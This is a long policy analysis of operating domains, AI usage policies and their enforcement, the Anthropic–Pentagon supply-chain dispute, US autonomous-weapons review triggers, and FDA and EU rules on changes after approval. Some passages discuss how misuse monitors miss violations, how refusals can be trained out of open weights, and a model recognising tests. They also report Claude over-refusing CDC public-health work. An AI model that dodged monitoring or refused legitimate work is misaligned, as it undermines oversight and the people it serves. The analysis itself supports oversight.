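An operating domain excludes only the conditions that somebody thought to name. Cruise's car was on a permitted street when a pedestrian landed in front of it. During the power cut, Waymo's cars handled thousands of dark traffic signals, but the company had not prepared enough remote help for so many requests at once. Testing cars one at a time would probably not have revealed the shortage, because the requests became a problem only when hundreds of cars made them together.

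Regulators can make the domain adjustable. Under the 2026 rules, emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. This should help with fires and floods if someone recognises the danger in time, but it may not help when a car is already stuck and waiting for remote staff.

### Pressure to widen too soon

Companies earn more from a larger area, but good average results can hide bad results in one part of it. Suppose a new district accounts for 5% of Waymo's miles and has ten times the company's present injury-crash rate. The overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.97 per million miles, still 74% below the human benchmark. But the new district's rate would be 6.7, well above that benchmark. Regulators therefore need separate results for each new area, and each area must be large enough to produce them in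 a reasonable time.

California requires companies to drive the 25,000 extra test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain", but sets no minimum for the newly added part of that domain. If the new part made up 5% of the domain and the company spread its miles evenly, it would drive only 1,250 of them there. The DMV can ask for more information, but the rules set no maximum crash rate for a company seeking to expand.

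The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal by one commissioner, would make public the domains of driverless pilot services. Tesla opposed this, arguing that domains contain trade secrets. The proposal would not require experienced companies to attest again to their on-road experience when their domain changes. Los Angeles's transport department had asked for a new attestation when a company adds something like motorways. It had a good argument, because experience at 30 mph is weak evidence that a vehicle can stop safely at 65.

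Waiting can also cause harm. Waymo cites modelling by the research organisation RAND in which introducing self-driving cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting until they were much safer. This is a reason to expand once the evidence from one area is good, but not to assume that the cars will be equally safe in the next area.

### Surroundings that a system cannot sense

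Built-in limits work only if the system can detect when it has reached them. A robotaxi can measure its position and speed very accurately. The armed vehicle in Buchan's example could enforce its speed limit in the same way, but it could not detect civilians hidden indoors.

Limits are even harder to build into a general-purpose chatbot, because safe use often depends on facts about the user. Its software can block certain topics, but a question about a drug dose may be worded the same way whether it comes from a nurse, a worried parent or someone planning to harm a relative. Developers can still release a model in stages, but they have to set the limits by account and type of request, both of which are easier to disguise than a physical location.

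## Setting terms of use for general-purpose AI models

A company that releases a general-purpose AI model approves uses it has never seen. It reports its tests in a system card and sets out the approved uses in a usage policy, but its customers decide which products to build with the model and whom to sell them to.

### What the card leaves out

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the forerunner of the system card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). The card would list a model's intended uses, unsuitable uses, and test results for different groups of people and different conditions, such as lighting. This suits software with one job, like detecting smiles in photographs. A chatbot's system card covers far more, including dangerous capabilities and some of the safeguards around the model, but it can't report results for every product customers might build. As with the sepsis alarm,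 a hospital that wants the model to summarise patients' notes will usually have to test it on its own records.

Developers often test a model offline, and may test it without the filters and monitoring used with it in a product. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* therefore advises lawyers not to assume that a system card describes how the model behaves in production.

Many cards are also incomplete. Liang and colleagues' *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. The largest companies write longer documents but aren't necessarily more open. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* grades big developers on what they disclose, and their average score fell from 58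 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The fall may partly reflect new questions and newly graded companies. The index found that companies were especially secretive about how people use their models after release, so outsiders can't estimate p(c) either.

A vague card can still have legal consequences for customers. According to Business Law Today, if a card mentions a risk, people harmed by a product may argue that the company selling it should have known about that risk. A warning that the model sometimes gives wrong medical answers would put an app maker on notice, even if it included no error rate.

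### One medical app under two policies

*API usage policy*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, described a chat app in which OpenAI's model acted as "an expert longevity doctor". The app was becoming popular and the developer wanted to make money from it, but OpenAI at the time required a qualified professional to review tailored medical advice and also required disclosure.

Both Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still restrict such an app, but in different ways. The table compares the versions in force in late November 2026.

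| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which advice does the rule cover? | Diagnosing a condition, recommending treatment, or interpreting a person's symptoms or test results for such purposes | Tailored advice "that requires a license" |
| Who must be involved? | A qualified person, licensed where the law requires it, who can change the advice | A licensed professional |
| What must that person do? | Review the advice before it reaches the patient | Have "appropriate involvement" |
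| Who must tell the patient that AI produced the advice? | Whoever uses the model to provide it | Nobody, under this clause |
| What may the app not claim? | That the patient is talking to a human | That the AI has professional credentials |
| What falls outside the rule? | General information, and help in understanding a diagnosis the patient already has | Advice that needs no licence, and exceptions that OpenAI approves |

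Under Anthropic's rule, the longevity app couldn't answer personal medical questions instantly, because a professional would have to read each answer first. If the app gave 2,000 such answers a day and each took three minutes to review, the reviews would take 100 hours a day, which would require more than twelve doctors working eight-hour shifts. An app maker could avoid the reviews by giving only general information, but users would keep asking about themselves.

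OpenAI's rule is easier to meet because its policy doesn't define "appropriate involvement". This could mean that a doctor reads every answer, or that a doctor helped design the app and checks a sample each month. However, the app would probably have to stop presenting itself as a doctor. A separate clause requires human review before a customer automates high-stakes actions in medicine, law and other sensitive areas, but the reviewer needs no particular qualification.

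The rules on legal advice differ in a similar way. Anthropic's rule covers advice to an individual about a specific legal matter, and documents prepared for that person to sign or file. It applies even where the law lets anyone do this work, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only where the work needs a licence.

Anthropic also waives human review for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person, such as paying an insurance claim. This is sensible because the person needs less protection and reviewers can spend their time on refusals. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update* limited these rules to outputs that reach consumers. They now apply when the model's output is used to advise or decide about a particular individual, so they also cover an employer privately ranking job applicants.

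Neither rule does much for a person who asks Claude or ChatGPT directly about chest pain, because both apply to customers who advise somebody else, and no doctor reads the answers from the developer's own chatbot. When OpenAI introduced its licensed-advice clause in October 2025, ChatGPT went on answering medical and legal questions as before, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. The law firm saw the change mainly as an attempt to limit liability, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms in much the same way. The terms may still protect patients if they lead app makers to hire doctors, but I know of no published count of how many have done so.

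### How developers enforce their rules

OpenAI used to review individual uses before they went live. According to the changelog in its usage policies, it had detailed requirements for each type of application in 2021 and a formal app review by March 2022. It stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, then dropped registration in November and turned to monitoring. The latest policy brings back prior approval for customers in national security, intelligence or law enforcement, and for platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI can also allow a specific partner to do something the policy forbids. This exception is the closest thing in either policy to a drug regulator's approval, because it covers only that partner, for a specific use and under specific conditions.

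For most other customers, developers combine several means of enforcement. The first is training the model to refuse. Refusals need no staff, but the model often can't tell who is asking. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its suppliers to make the model usable for public health work.

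Providers can use account checks to get the missing information about the user. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and approved customers can get adjusted safeguards. These checks confirm who the customer is, but not what each employee later asks the model to do.

Automated monitoring covers what users actually ask, but it works poorly when violations are rare. Suppose users hold 10 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them break the rules. A monitor that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other conversations would flag 900 violations and about 50,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. A stricter threshold might reduce the false alarms to 1,000, leaving the developer a manageable number of alarms to check, but catch only 500 of the 1,000 violations.

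When developers find a violation, they can warn the customer, limit its access or close its account, and OpenAI lets customers appeal. A ban works best against a company that depends on its account, because someone who can open a new one under another name loses much less. Both developers do forbid people from getting around their restrictions.

Neither policy gives figures for how many violations the developer misses. Counting banned accounts wouldn't show this, because a rising number could mean better detection or more abuse. A developer could estimate it by having outsiders open test accounts, break specified rules and record how many attempts the developer stops. It could also have experts read a random sample of conversations, with privacy protections, and compare their findings with the monitor's.

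### Models that the developer cannot watch

Most of these means depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. They weaken when the customer runs the model on a private network, and weaken further when anyone can download the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Means of enforcement | Developer runs the model | Customer runs it privately | Anyone can download it |
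|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work, with errors | Work, with errors | Users can train them away |
| Account checks | Possible at any time | Possible before delivery | None, once copies circulate |
| Monitoring | Developer can see misuse | Only if the customer shares its records | None |
| Bans | Developer can cut off access | Developer can withhold the next model | No effect on existing copies |
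| Contract | Enforceable if the developer learns of a breach | The same, but breaches are harder to discover | A licence with users the developer can't identify |

Private use lets a hospital keep patients' records on its own computers, and lets an army use a model without sending secret plans to a supplier. Downloadable weights also let independent researchers study a model, and let customers keep using it if the developer changes its prices or closes. But a developer deciding whether to release weights should assume that some users will ignore its policy, and should base the decision on what the model can do without its safeguards.

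### What European law requires makers to pass on

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems. It must help those companies understand what the model can and can't do, and meet their own legal duties. The minimum contents include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, its usage policy, its technical requirements and some information about its training data. The list doesn't include test results, so a provider might supply every listed item without telling customers the model's error rates.

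The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency chapter contains a standard documentation form, and signatories promise to keep their documentation up to date and normally to answer customers' requests for more information within 14 days. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can fine model providers from 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

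Article 25 of the EU AI Act treats a customer as the provider of a high-risk system if it changes a general chatbot's purpose so that the chatbot becomes high-risk, for instance by using it to screen job applicants. The customer must then assess the risks, keep technical documentation and arrange human oversight. The original provider normally has to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore shift much of the work to a customer that didn't train the model and may not know how it fails.

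These high-risk duties start later than the documentation duty. Under the 2024 text, they would apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay that could last until December 2027. Until the duties apply to a system, a company that repurposes it does not take on a high-risk provider's duties.

### The limits that the Pentagon rejected

European law assumes that the maker is at least as powerful as its customers. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested what happens when the customer is more powerful. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began.

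US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's work was looser than its commercial one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials didn't treat these limits as a security problem at first. They gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

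That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He objected to mass surveillance partly on the grounds that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. The reliability argument is a claim about r(c), so tests could support or refute it. No test of the model could settle the surveillance argument, because it claims that lawful use is too low a standard.

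On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

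The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier must not decide which lawful operations go ahead. According to Michael, Anthropic told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. At the appeal hearing, a government lawyer called the limits a demand for "an operational veto", Courthouse News reported. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

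The telephone call is the Pentagon's best example, because a commander can't wait for a supplier's permission during an operation. But the call concerned exceptions to two limits written in advance. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the operation in question, and he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

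### Why two courts disagreed

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising the government's views on AI, had punished it without a proper chance to respond, and had misused the procurement law. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

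Anthropic challenged the second designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three judges upheld the designation. They held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions, and had good reason to doubt whether Claude would perform as needed.

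The law before Judge Lin defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully control and "deny" to mean decline to allow, so the Pentagon didn't have to show bad intent. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who thought Congress was concerned with deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

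The courts also emphasised different but compatible facts about Anthropic's control over its models. Judge Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it is running there. Its limits on military use were purely contractual. The D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic trains Claude before delivery to refuse some tasks, and noted that such restrictions had stopped government users more than once. This puts makers in a difficult position, because trained refusals are the main safeguard that still works on a customer's private network, but the majority treated them as a reason to exclude the supplier.

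The Pentagon can test each new model for unwanted refusals before using it. Gregory Katsas, one of the majority judges, was not reassured by this kind of argument and said at the May hearing that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He was right that testing can't rule out surprises, especially if a model recognises that it is being tested. But the same is true of any model the Pentagon might buy instead, so unpredictability is a better argument for more testing than for excluding one supplier.

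Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In November the case was still open, and the appeals court's ruling stood.

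### What the dispute says about binding a powerful user

Anthropic was able to refuse terms it disliked, but it told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Few smaller companies could take that risk. The government also had some reason to compromise, since it kept discussing Anthropic's Mythos model with the company after the designation.

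The case provides no evidence on whether the limits changed what the military did. Anthropic could not see whether anyone broke them, and the courts had to decide whether the Pentagon could punish the company, not whether soldiers had followed the policy. A limit on autonomous weapons would be easier to check if an independent inspector with security clearance could examine the Pentagon's records. The inspector would do this after an operation, which would also answer the Pentagon's objection to calling a supplier during one.

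Switching suppliers doesn't necessarily remove such limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal as Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down. But OpenAI's current policy requires national security customers to preserve human judgement over the use of force and bars mass domestic surveillance. The policy doesn't explain how OpenAI would detect a breach. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a message to his staff.

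### Early access for the US government

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

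The arrangement appears to review models more than uses. Thirty days before release, officials can test whether a model helps with cyber-attacks, but no hospitals or law firms are using it yet. A limited release restricts who may use a model, so it could work like a condition of approval if officials explained which users were acceptable and what evidence would justify admitting more. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Without that information, a hospital can't tell whether the government considered medical use, and should not treat a model's release as evidence that anyone did.

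## Deciding in advance which changes reopen the review

The maker of a model, weapon or medical device can change it the day after officials finish examining it, and someone then has to decide whether the old approval covers the new version. Regulators and armed forces have three main options. They can repeat the review after any *material change*, meaning one big enough to undermine the reasons for the approval. They can keep reviewing the system for as long as it stays in use. Or they can approve a set of future changes at the start, so that the maker can make them without asking again.

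### Small steps away from an approved version

A rule about material change needs a baseline. Suppose a reviewer approves a model that is right 95% of the time and wants to see it again if accuracy drops by more than one percentage point. If the maker compares each update only with the version just before it, six updates that each lower accuracy by 0.8 points would bring it down to 90.2% without a new review. Comparing each update with the approved version would trigger a review at the second update, when the total drop reaches 1.6 points.

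In symbols, let r₀ be the risk of the approved version, rₖ the risk after the kth update, and δ the largest increase the reviewer will tolerate. The trigger should be

rₖ − r₀ > δ

and not rₖ − rₖ₋₁ > δ.

The maker also has to test an update to learn how much it matters, even though the threshold was meant partly to avoid testing. Many rules are therefore based on the kind of change instead of its measured effect.

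### Five triggers in a Pentagon directive

Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains a detailed list of such changes. It applies to weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces field it. The legal review described earlier is a separate requirement.

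A modified version of an approved weapon has to go through both approvals again if it differs enough to fall outside the scope of the earlier decision. The directive names five kinds of difference. The examples below apply them to the armed vehicle from Buchan's illustration.

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | New software for recognising enemy fighters |
| Intended missions | Patrolling a road instead of guarding a base |
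| Intended operating environments | A town instead of open country |
| Intended targets | People on motorcycles as well as on foot |
| Expected enemy countermeasures | The enemy starts jamming the stop signal |

Only the first item is necessarily a change to the machine, so the list covers the surroundings better than most. It also uses the approved weapon as the baseline, so a programme cannot get round the rule by making a series of small changes.

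The directive sets no numerical threshold for a substantial change. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when one of the services or agencies asks. The people who want the change are therefore likely to be the first to judge whether it is substantial, and a new review would delay them.

Three of the triggers also depend on the word "intended". The trigger applies if planners write a new mission for the vehicle, but a unit can gradually move its patrols from open country into the edge of a town without any plan changing. Elsewhere, the directive addresses this by requiring commanders to use weapons consistently with their testing and approval, and by requiring the senior officials to verify, before fielding a weapon, that someone is monitoring it for "changes in operational environment, data inputs, and use". But the directive sets no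 threshold at which the monitoring should lead to a new review.

Smaller changes get a lighter check. After a weapon's first operational tests, the programme must test any further change to make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features. This division is sensible because three of the Pentagon's most senior officials can't examine every software patch.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

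Some weapons do not need the panel's review. The largest exempt group is *semi-autonomous* weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at objects, such as incoming missiles. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are exempt too. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

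The exemptions make sense where the approved uses are narrow and a person is watching. A commander who wants to use an exempt weapon in some other way must first get the senior approval that the exemption waived. But whether a weapon is exempt can depend on orders that are easy to change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If the armed forces dropped that step, the drone would go from semi-autonomous to autonomous, possibly with very little modification.

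The battlefield can also change a weapon's category within minutes. In another of Just Security's examples, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that a patrol aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that the operator selected. No panel can meet in that time, so the reviewer would have to foresee the problem and tell operators what to do when a formation breaks up, for example by having the drones prompt them for a new decision.

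Modern forces also use software that assigns targets to many drones at once. An update to that software could change which targets the drones attack without changing the drones themselves. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the commanding software whenever it can select and engage targets without an operator. CSIS wants the United States to adopt autonomy faster, so the proposal isn't meant to slow the armed forces down. Under the wider definition, the directive's list of triggers would cover changes to the software that chooses the targets.

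The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't limit how long a waiver lasts or require a full review afterwards. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on these waivers among the notable parts of the 2026 defence authorisation act. The Emerging Technology Observatory summarises a provision that requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Some of this information can be in a classified annex. Congress would know about each waiver, but the notice wouldn't make the waiver end on the expected date.

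### A revision with no published result

Outsiders know very little about how the directive works in practice. In October 2023, nine months after the current version took effect, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was staying quiet about its reviews. Just Security interprets the policy to mean that US forces currently lack authority to deploy offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and knows of no reports that they have, but adds that the Pentagon has never said so directly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the department is not publicly known to use any of the most advanced AI models inside an autonomous weapon. Without counts of the modified weapons that programmes sent back to the panel and those they decided not to send, outsiders can't tell whether the five triggers work.

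On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. But the annual review covers only the policy and doesn't require anyone to re-examine weapons approved under an older version. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update, asking how the Pentagon would offset them if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no revised directive appears to have been published since.

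The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system used on missions without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement supports any rule about material change, because reviewers can't assess an update they don't know about. But it could also delay repairs. Directive 3000.09 calls for forces to be able to reprogram a weapon quickly when it behaves in unintended ways, so a supplier that finds a dangerous fault needs a fast route to approval. One option is to let the user switch off the faulty function at once while the reviewer examines the repair.

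According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft on 10 June that would put parts of the directive into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses would be especially useful because they can reveal a change in conditions before it kills anyone. The directive makes the office that oversees operational testing responsible for standards on collecting data after fielding, but that office faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds in the same year.

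### Whether a legal review should ever end

Some lawyers want reviews to continue throughout a weapon's life, but Buchan rejects continuous review. Australia favours an approach that covers the whole life cycle. At the Geneva talks in 2019, it described a system of control that begins with the law and the weapon's design, continues through testing, training and the orders for each operation, and ends with an evaluation after use.

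The wording of Article 36 supports Buchan because it covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, all of which normally come before forces use it. A review is also supposed to prevent unlawful use, and examining a behaviour only after it has appeared in combat is closer to investigating than to reviewing.

Keeping reviews open indefinitely also raises practical objections. Sweden's reviewers would have far more work if every weapon already in service stayed on their list. Commanders need a decision they can rely on, and if a review never ends, it may be unclear on a given day whether a weapon has approval.

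The life-cycle approach is better at handling facts that change after adoption. The enemy may find a way to disguise its vehicles, or a force may use the weapon in a different kind of war. A reviewer who has finished the review won't learn of either change unless somebody reports it. Australia's approach gives people at each later stage a reason to check for such changes, though not all of these checks are legal reviews in the sense of Article 36.

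The two positions are largely compatible. States that review weapons generally treat a modified weapon as new if the modification could matter legally, and the ICRC takes the same view. Engineers and commanders can therefore monitor a weapon continuously, while lawyers review it again only when the monitoring shows a significant change. For a weapon whose software stays fixed between updates, this gives most of the benefit of continuous review with much less work. It works less well for a weapon that can change itself.

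### Weapons that learn in the field

Developers usually train a system's software and freeze it before sending it out. In principle, though, a weapon could continue to learn on the battlefield. For example, it might learn to aim slightly ahead of moving vehicles because it hits them more often that way. Its goal would be the same, but its behaviour would no longer be exactly what the reviewer saw.

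To approve such a weapon only once, a reviewer would have to predict what it might encounter, what it would learn from each event, and whether all its resulting behaviour would be lawful. This is probably possible only for weapons with very tight limits. If each engagement could involve any of the 1,024 combinations of conditions in the earlier testing example, a weapon that learns from ten engagements in a row could have any of 1,024¹⁰ histories, or about 10³⁰. An intelligent enemy may also try to mislead the weapon as it learns.

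Later reviews are the obvious answer, and many writers on the subject support them. The difficulty is the interval between reviews. If the weapon can learn an unlawful behaviour on Monday and the lawyers come on Friday, it has spent four days operating outside any review. Each review must therefore cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next one. Let B(n) be the set of behaviours it could reach within n engagements, and L the set that the reviewer has found lawful in the planned circumstances. The next review must take place while

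B(n) ⊂ L

still holds.

Suppose the reviewer approved a weapon because it fires only when the nearest civilian is at least 60 metres from the target, and would accept as little as 50 metres for this weapon and mission. If learning can reduce the 60-metre distance by at most one metre every ten engagements, the next review is due before the weapon completes 100 engagements. The review should be scheduled by number of engagements rather than by date, because the weapon might take a year to reach 100 in a quiet sector and a week in heavy fighting. If nobody can say how fast the distance might shrink, the reviewer can't set a safe interval and should refuse to allow this kind of learning.

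How freely a weapon may learn therefore depends on the legal risk. It may safely learn to use less fuel or to recognise civilians more reliably. Programmers can also fix the 50-metre minimum so that learning can't alter it. Changes in aim that don't raise the risk to civilians then need no further legal review. If learning increases that risk or creates a new kind of risk, people have to decide again whether the force is taking all feasible precautions.

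Even a well-chosen schedule could be hard to keep. Reviewers may be unable to reach weapons in a combat zone, and each weapon may have learned something different. If 200 armed vehicles learn separately and each review takes two days, one round takes 400 working days. The vehicles could report their own changes automatically, but the reviewer would have to trust the reporting software. A simpler option is to collect data from the whole fleet, train one new version at a base, test it and send it to every vehicle. The force would adapt more slowly, but the reviewer would have one version to assess instead of 200.

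### Approving changes to a medical device before they happen

Medical regulators have the same problem with diagnostic software, which improves as its maker gets more data. A US maker normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has also let the maker submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device, listing the changes it expects to make. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can make those changes without another submission.

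The agency's guidance on AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The first describes each change. The second sets out the method for making and checking the changes, including the data the maker will use, how it will retrain the model, what results the new version must achieve, and how it will deliver the update to users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the method controls those risks.

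Suppose a program looks for collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays and moves suspicious images to the front of the radiologist's queue. The FDA has authorised it for X-ray machines from two manufacturers. The program's maker expects hospitals to buy machines from a third, so its plan includes extending the program to those machines.

| Part of the plan | What it contains in this example |
|---|---|
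| Description | Retrain the model to read adult chest X-rays from a third make of machine |
| Method | Test on 300 new images of collapsed lungs, 60 of them from the third make, and find at least 90% on each make. Also test on healthy lungs, with a limit on false alarms |
| Impact assessment | The model might get worse on the first two makes, so test all three before release |

A year later the maker retrains the model, which then detects 285 of the 300 collapsed lungs (95%). It detects 234 of 240 on the old makes (97.5%) but only 51 of 60 on the new one (85%). The update fails, so the maker may not release it under the plan, although a plan that set only an overall target would have allowed it.

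The maker then improves the model and tests it on a fresh set of images, because the old set influenced the repair. The improved model finds 57 of 60 on the new machines, does as well as before on the others and stays within the limit on false alarms, so the maker can release the update without going back to the FDA. But with only 60 images, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate on the new machines runs from about 86% to 98%, so the FDA would have had good reason to demand a larger sample when it examined the plan.

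Suppose the maker wants to offer the program for children. Children's chests look different on X-rays, none of the tests in the plan include children, and the FDA never considered this group of patients. The maker needs a new submission even if its own tests on children go perfectly, because the FDA agreed in advance only to a method for one kind of change.

A plan that lists the permitted changes in advance requires the maker to set the tests and pass marks before it sees the results. After spending a year on an update, a company may find reasons to accept a score it would have rejected at the start. But the FDA has to judge changes that don't exist yet. A plan to "improve performance with new data" could cover almost anything, so the agency's guidance asks for a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify. The maker will usually need another submission to change the plan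 itself.

To find out whether authorised plans work, the FDA could ask each maker how many updates it attempted, how many failed the agreed tests, and how the released versions performed in hospitals. If no update ever failed, the pass marks might be too low. A change made under a plan needs no application, so simply counting the devices with authorised plans would not separate makers that used their plans from those that never did.

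### European rules on modification and fine-tuning

The EU's AI Act combines a material change rule with advance approval. The provider of a high-risk system must show through a *conformity assessment* that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change made after release that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose the provider assessed it for. The rule applies even if the system stays with the same user.

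The Act makes an exception similar to the FDA's for systems that continue to learn. If the provider determined a change in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment, that change isn't a substantial modification. But the FDA examines a maker's plan and can reject it. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the same provider can write and approve the list of permitted changes. In those cases, nobody outside the provider checks the list unless a market surveillance authority asks to see the documents.

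A company that makes a substantial modification to another provider's high-risk system takes over that provider's duties. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which raises the question of when a company that *fine-tunes* such a model, by training it further on its own data, becomes responsible for the resulting model.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if, as a rough criterion, the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the company can't find out how much that was, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification. When the original provider continues to train its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, so the provider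 updates its documentation instead of starting again.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this limit. Engineers often estimate the number of operations in training as 6 × parameters (the model's adjustable values) × tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit, a third of that, would be 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁹, and a company would have to do this about 50,000 times to reach the limit.

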